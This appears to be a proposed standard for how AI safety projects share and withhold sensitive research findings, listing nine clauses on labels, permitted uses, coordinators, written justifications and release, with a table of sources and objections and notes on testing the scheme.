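1. The sender gives every finding a Traffic Light Protocol label and a date for reviewing the label.
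2. Recipients may use the finding only to assess it, to make AI systems safer or to protect their own systems, unless the sender agrees to more.
3. Each project names a coordinator, a deputy, and another project that will take over its records if it closes. The coordinator or deputy answers other members within three working days.
4. A project that withholds a finding writes one page on who could misuse it or use it to speed up AI development, how bad that would be, what would reduce the harm, who may see the finding, and when to reconsider. Somebody outside the project signs the page.
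5. The coordinator keeps a list of everyone who knows.
6. Recipients respect a label even if they disagree with it. They may discuss anything they already knew or later discover independently, and should keep dated proof.
7. The sender releases the finding once somebody else has published it or the danger has passed. If members disagree about this, the outside signer decides.
8. Anyone who leaks something by accident tells the sender within a day, and nobody punishes an honest mistake.
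9. Members may always report a danger or a breach of the law in confidence to a lawyer or a government body.

| Clause | Where it comes from | Main objection | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels | FIRST's protocol, with the review date from Navaie | Nervous senders will choose the strictest label every time | The review date makes them justify it again |
| 2. Permitted uses | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Nobody can check how recipients use a finding | Send anything that speeds up training only to people who don't build leading models |
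| 3. Coordinator | Conjecture's policy, and a reader who asked it for deadlines | Volunteers are too busy | A group this size should get few questions, and the deputy can answer some |
| 4. One-page reason | Navaie's template, with the question about speed from Wasil and colleagues | The signer is one more person who could leak | At 95% reliability each, going from five people to six lowers the chance of silence from 77% to 74% |
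| 5. List | Conjecture's access documents | A thief who finds it knows whom to target | Encrypt it and store it apart from the findings |
| 6. Respecting labels | Ruthenis's norm, with dated proof from Wasil and colleagues | People overestimate what they would have discovered alone | They can publish a hash of their notes before reading |
| 7. Release | Wasil and colleagues' repository | "The same finding" is a matter of opinion | The outside signer has read the finding and has less at stake |
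| 8. Mistakes | Conjecture's leniency, and the duty to report breaches in RUSI's suggested contracts | It excuses careless people | The sender can stop sharing with them |
| 9. Reporting | US trade secret law, and RUSI's protection for people who act in good faith | A member could call almost anything a danger | The clause covers confidential reports and not public posts |

The limit on use is the weakest clause because no wording can stop a member who changes jobs from quietly benefiting from a finding. But it prevents members from excusing such use by claiming that the label didn't cover it. The outside signer can also advise the sender not to circulate a finding at all.

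The signer will be the hardest person to find. Few people have both the right knowledge and the time, as porby discovered when looking for coordinators. But a project needs only one signer, for perhaps an hour or two a few times a year, and two projects can sign for each other. They should ideally change partners every year, because each would have a reason to be lenient with the other.

This standard leaves out Navaie's public log, because a log entry could reveal that a training trick exists. A project can get part of the log's benefit by publishing one hash of its whole register of decisions on the first of every month, even when nothing has changed. Outsiders then can't tell from the hash whether the project is hiding anything. If somebody later accuses the project of inventing its reasons after the fact, the project can reveal the old register and prove what it wrote at the time. However,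 outsiders can't object to a restriction they don't know about, so only members can challenge it while it lasts.

It also leaves out security rules, and a label gives no protection if somebody steals the sender's email. Members could agree separately on basic precautions such as hardware keys. The text is also not a proper contract as it stands. Projects that already know each other may be content with a promise, but strangers should ask a lawyer to attach the text to a non-disclosure agreement that specifies which country's courts would hear a dispute.

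The first project to sign would get some value immediately, because a list of who knows what, a named person to ask, and a written reason with a review date are useful even to a group that shares nothing with anyone else. That makes going first easier, which Conjecture's policy never did. The standard becomes useful for sharing once a second project signs, whereas porby's hub needed dozens of members before most questions would get an answer.

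Two projects could test a shared standard by exchanging a few harmless findings for three months and handling them as if they were dangerous. They would record how often someone misread a label, how long the coordinators took to reply, and how many hours the paperwork took. Each project could also ask a friend to pose as a stranger and try to get a member to reveal one of the findings by email. If the paperwork takes most of a day for each finding, the projects should shorten the form before they share anything sensitive.

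A lone researcher could also sign, with another project's coordinator as both deputy and outside signer. The researcher with the training trick would then have one person who had already promised to listen, answer within three days and keep quiet.
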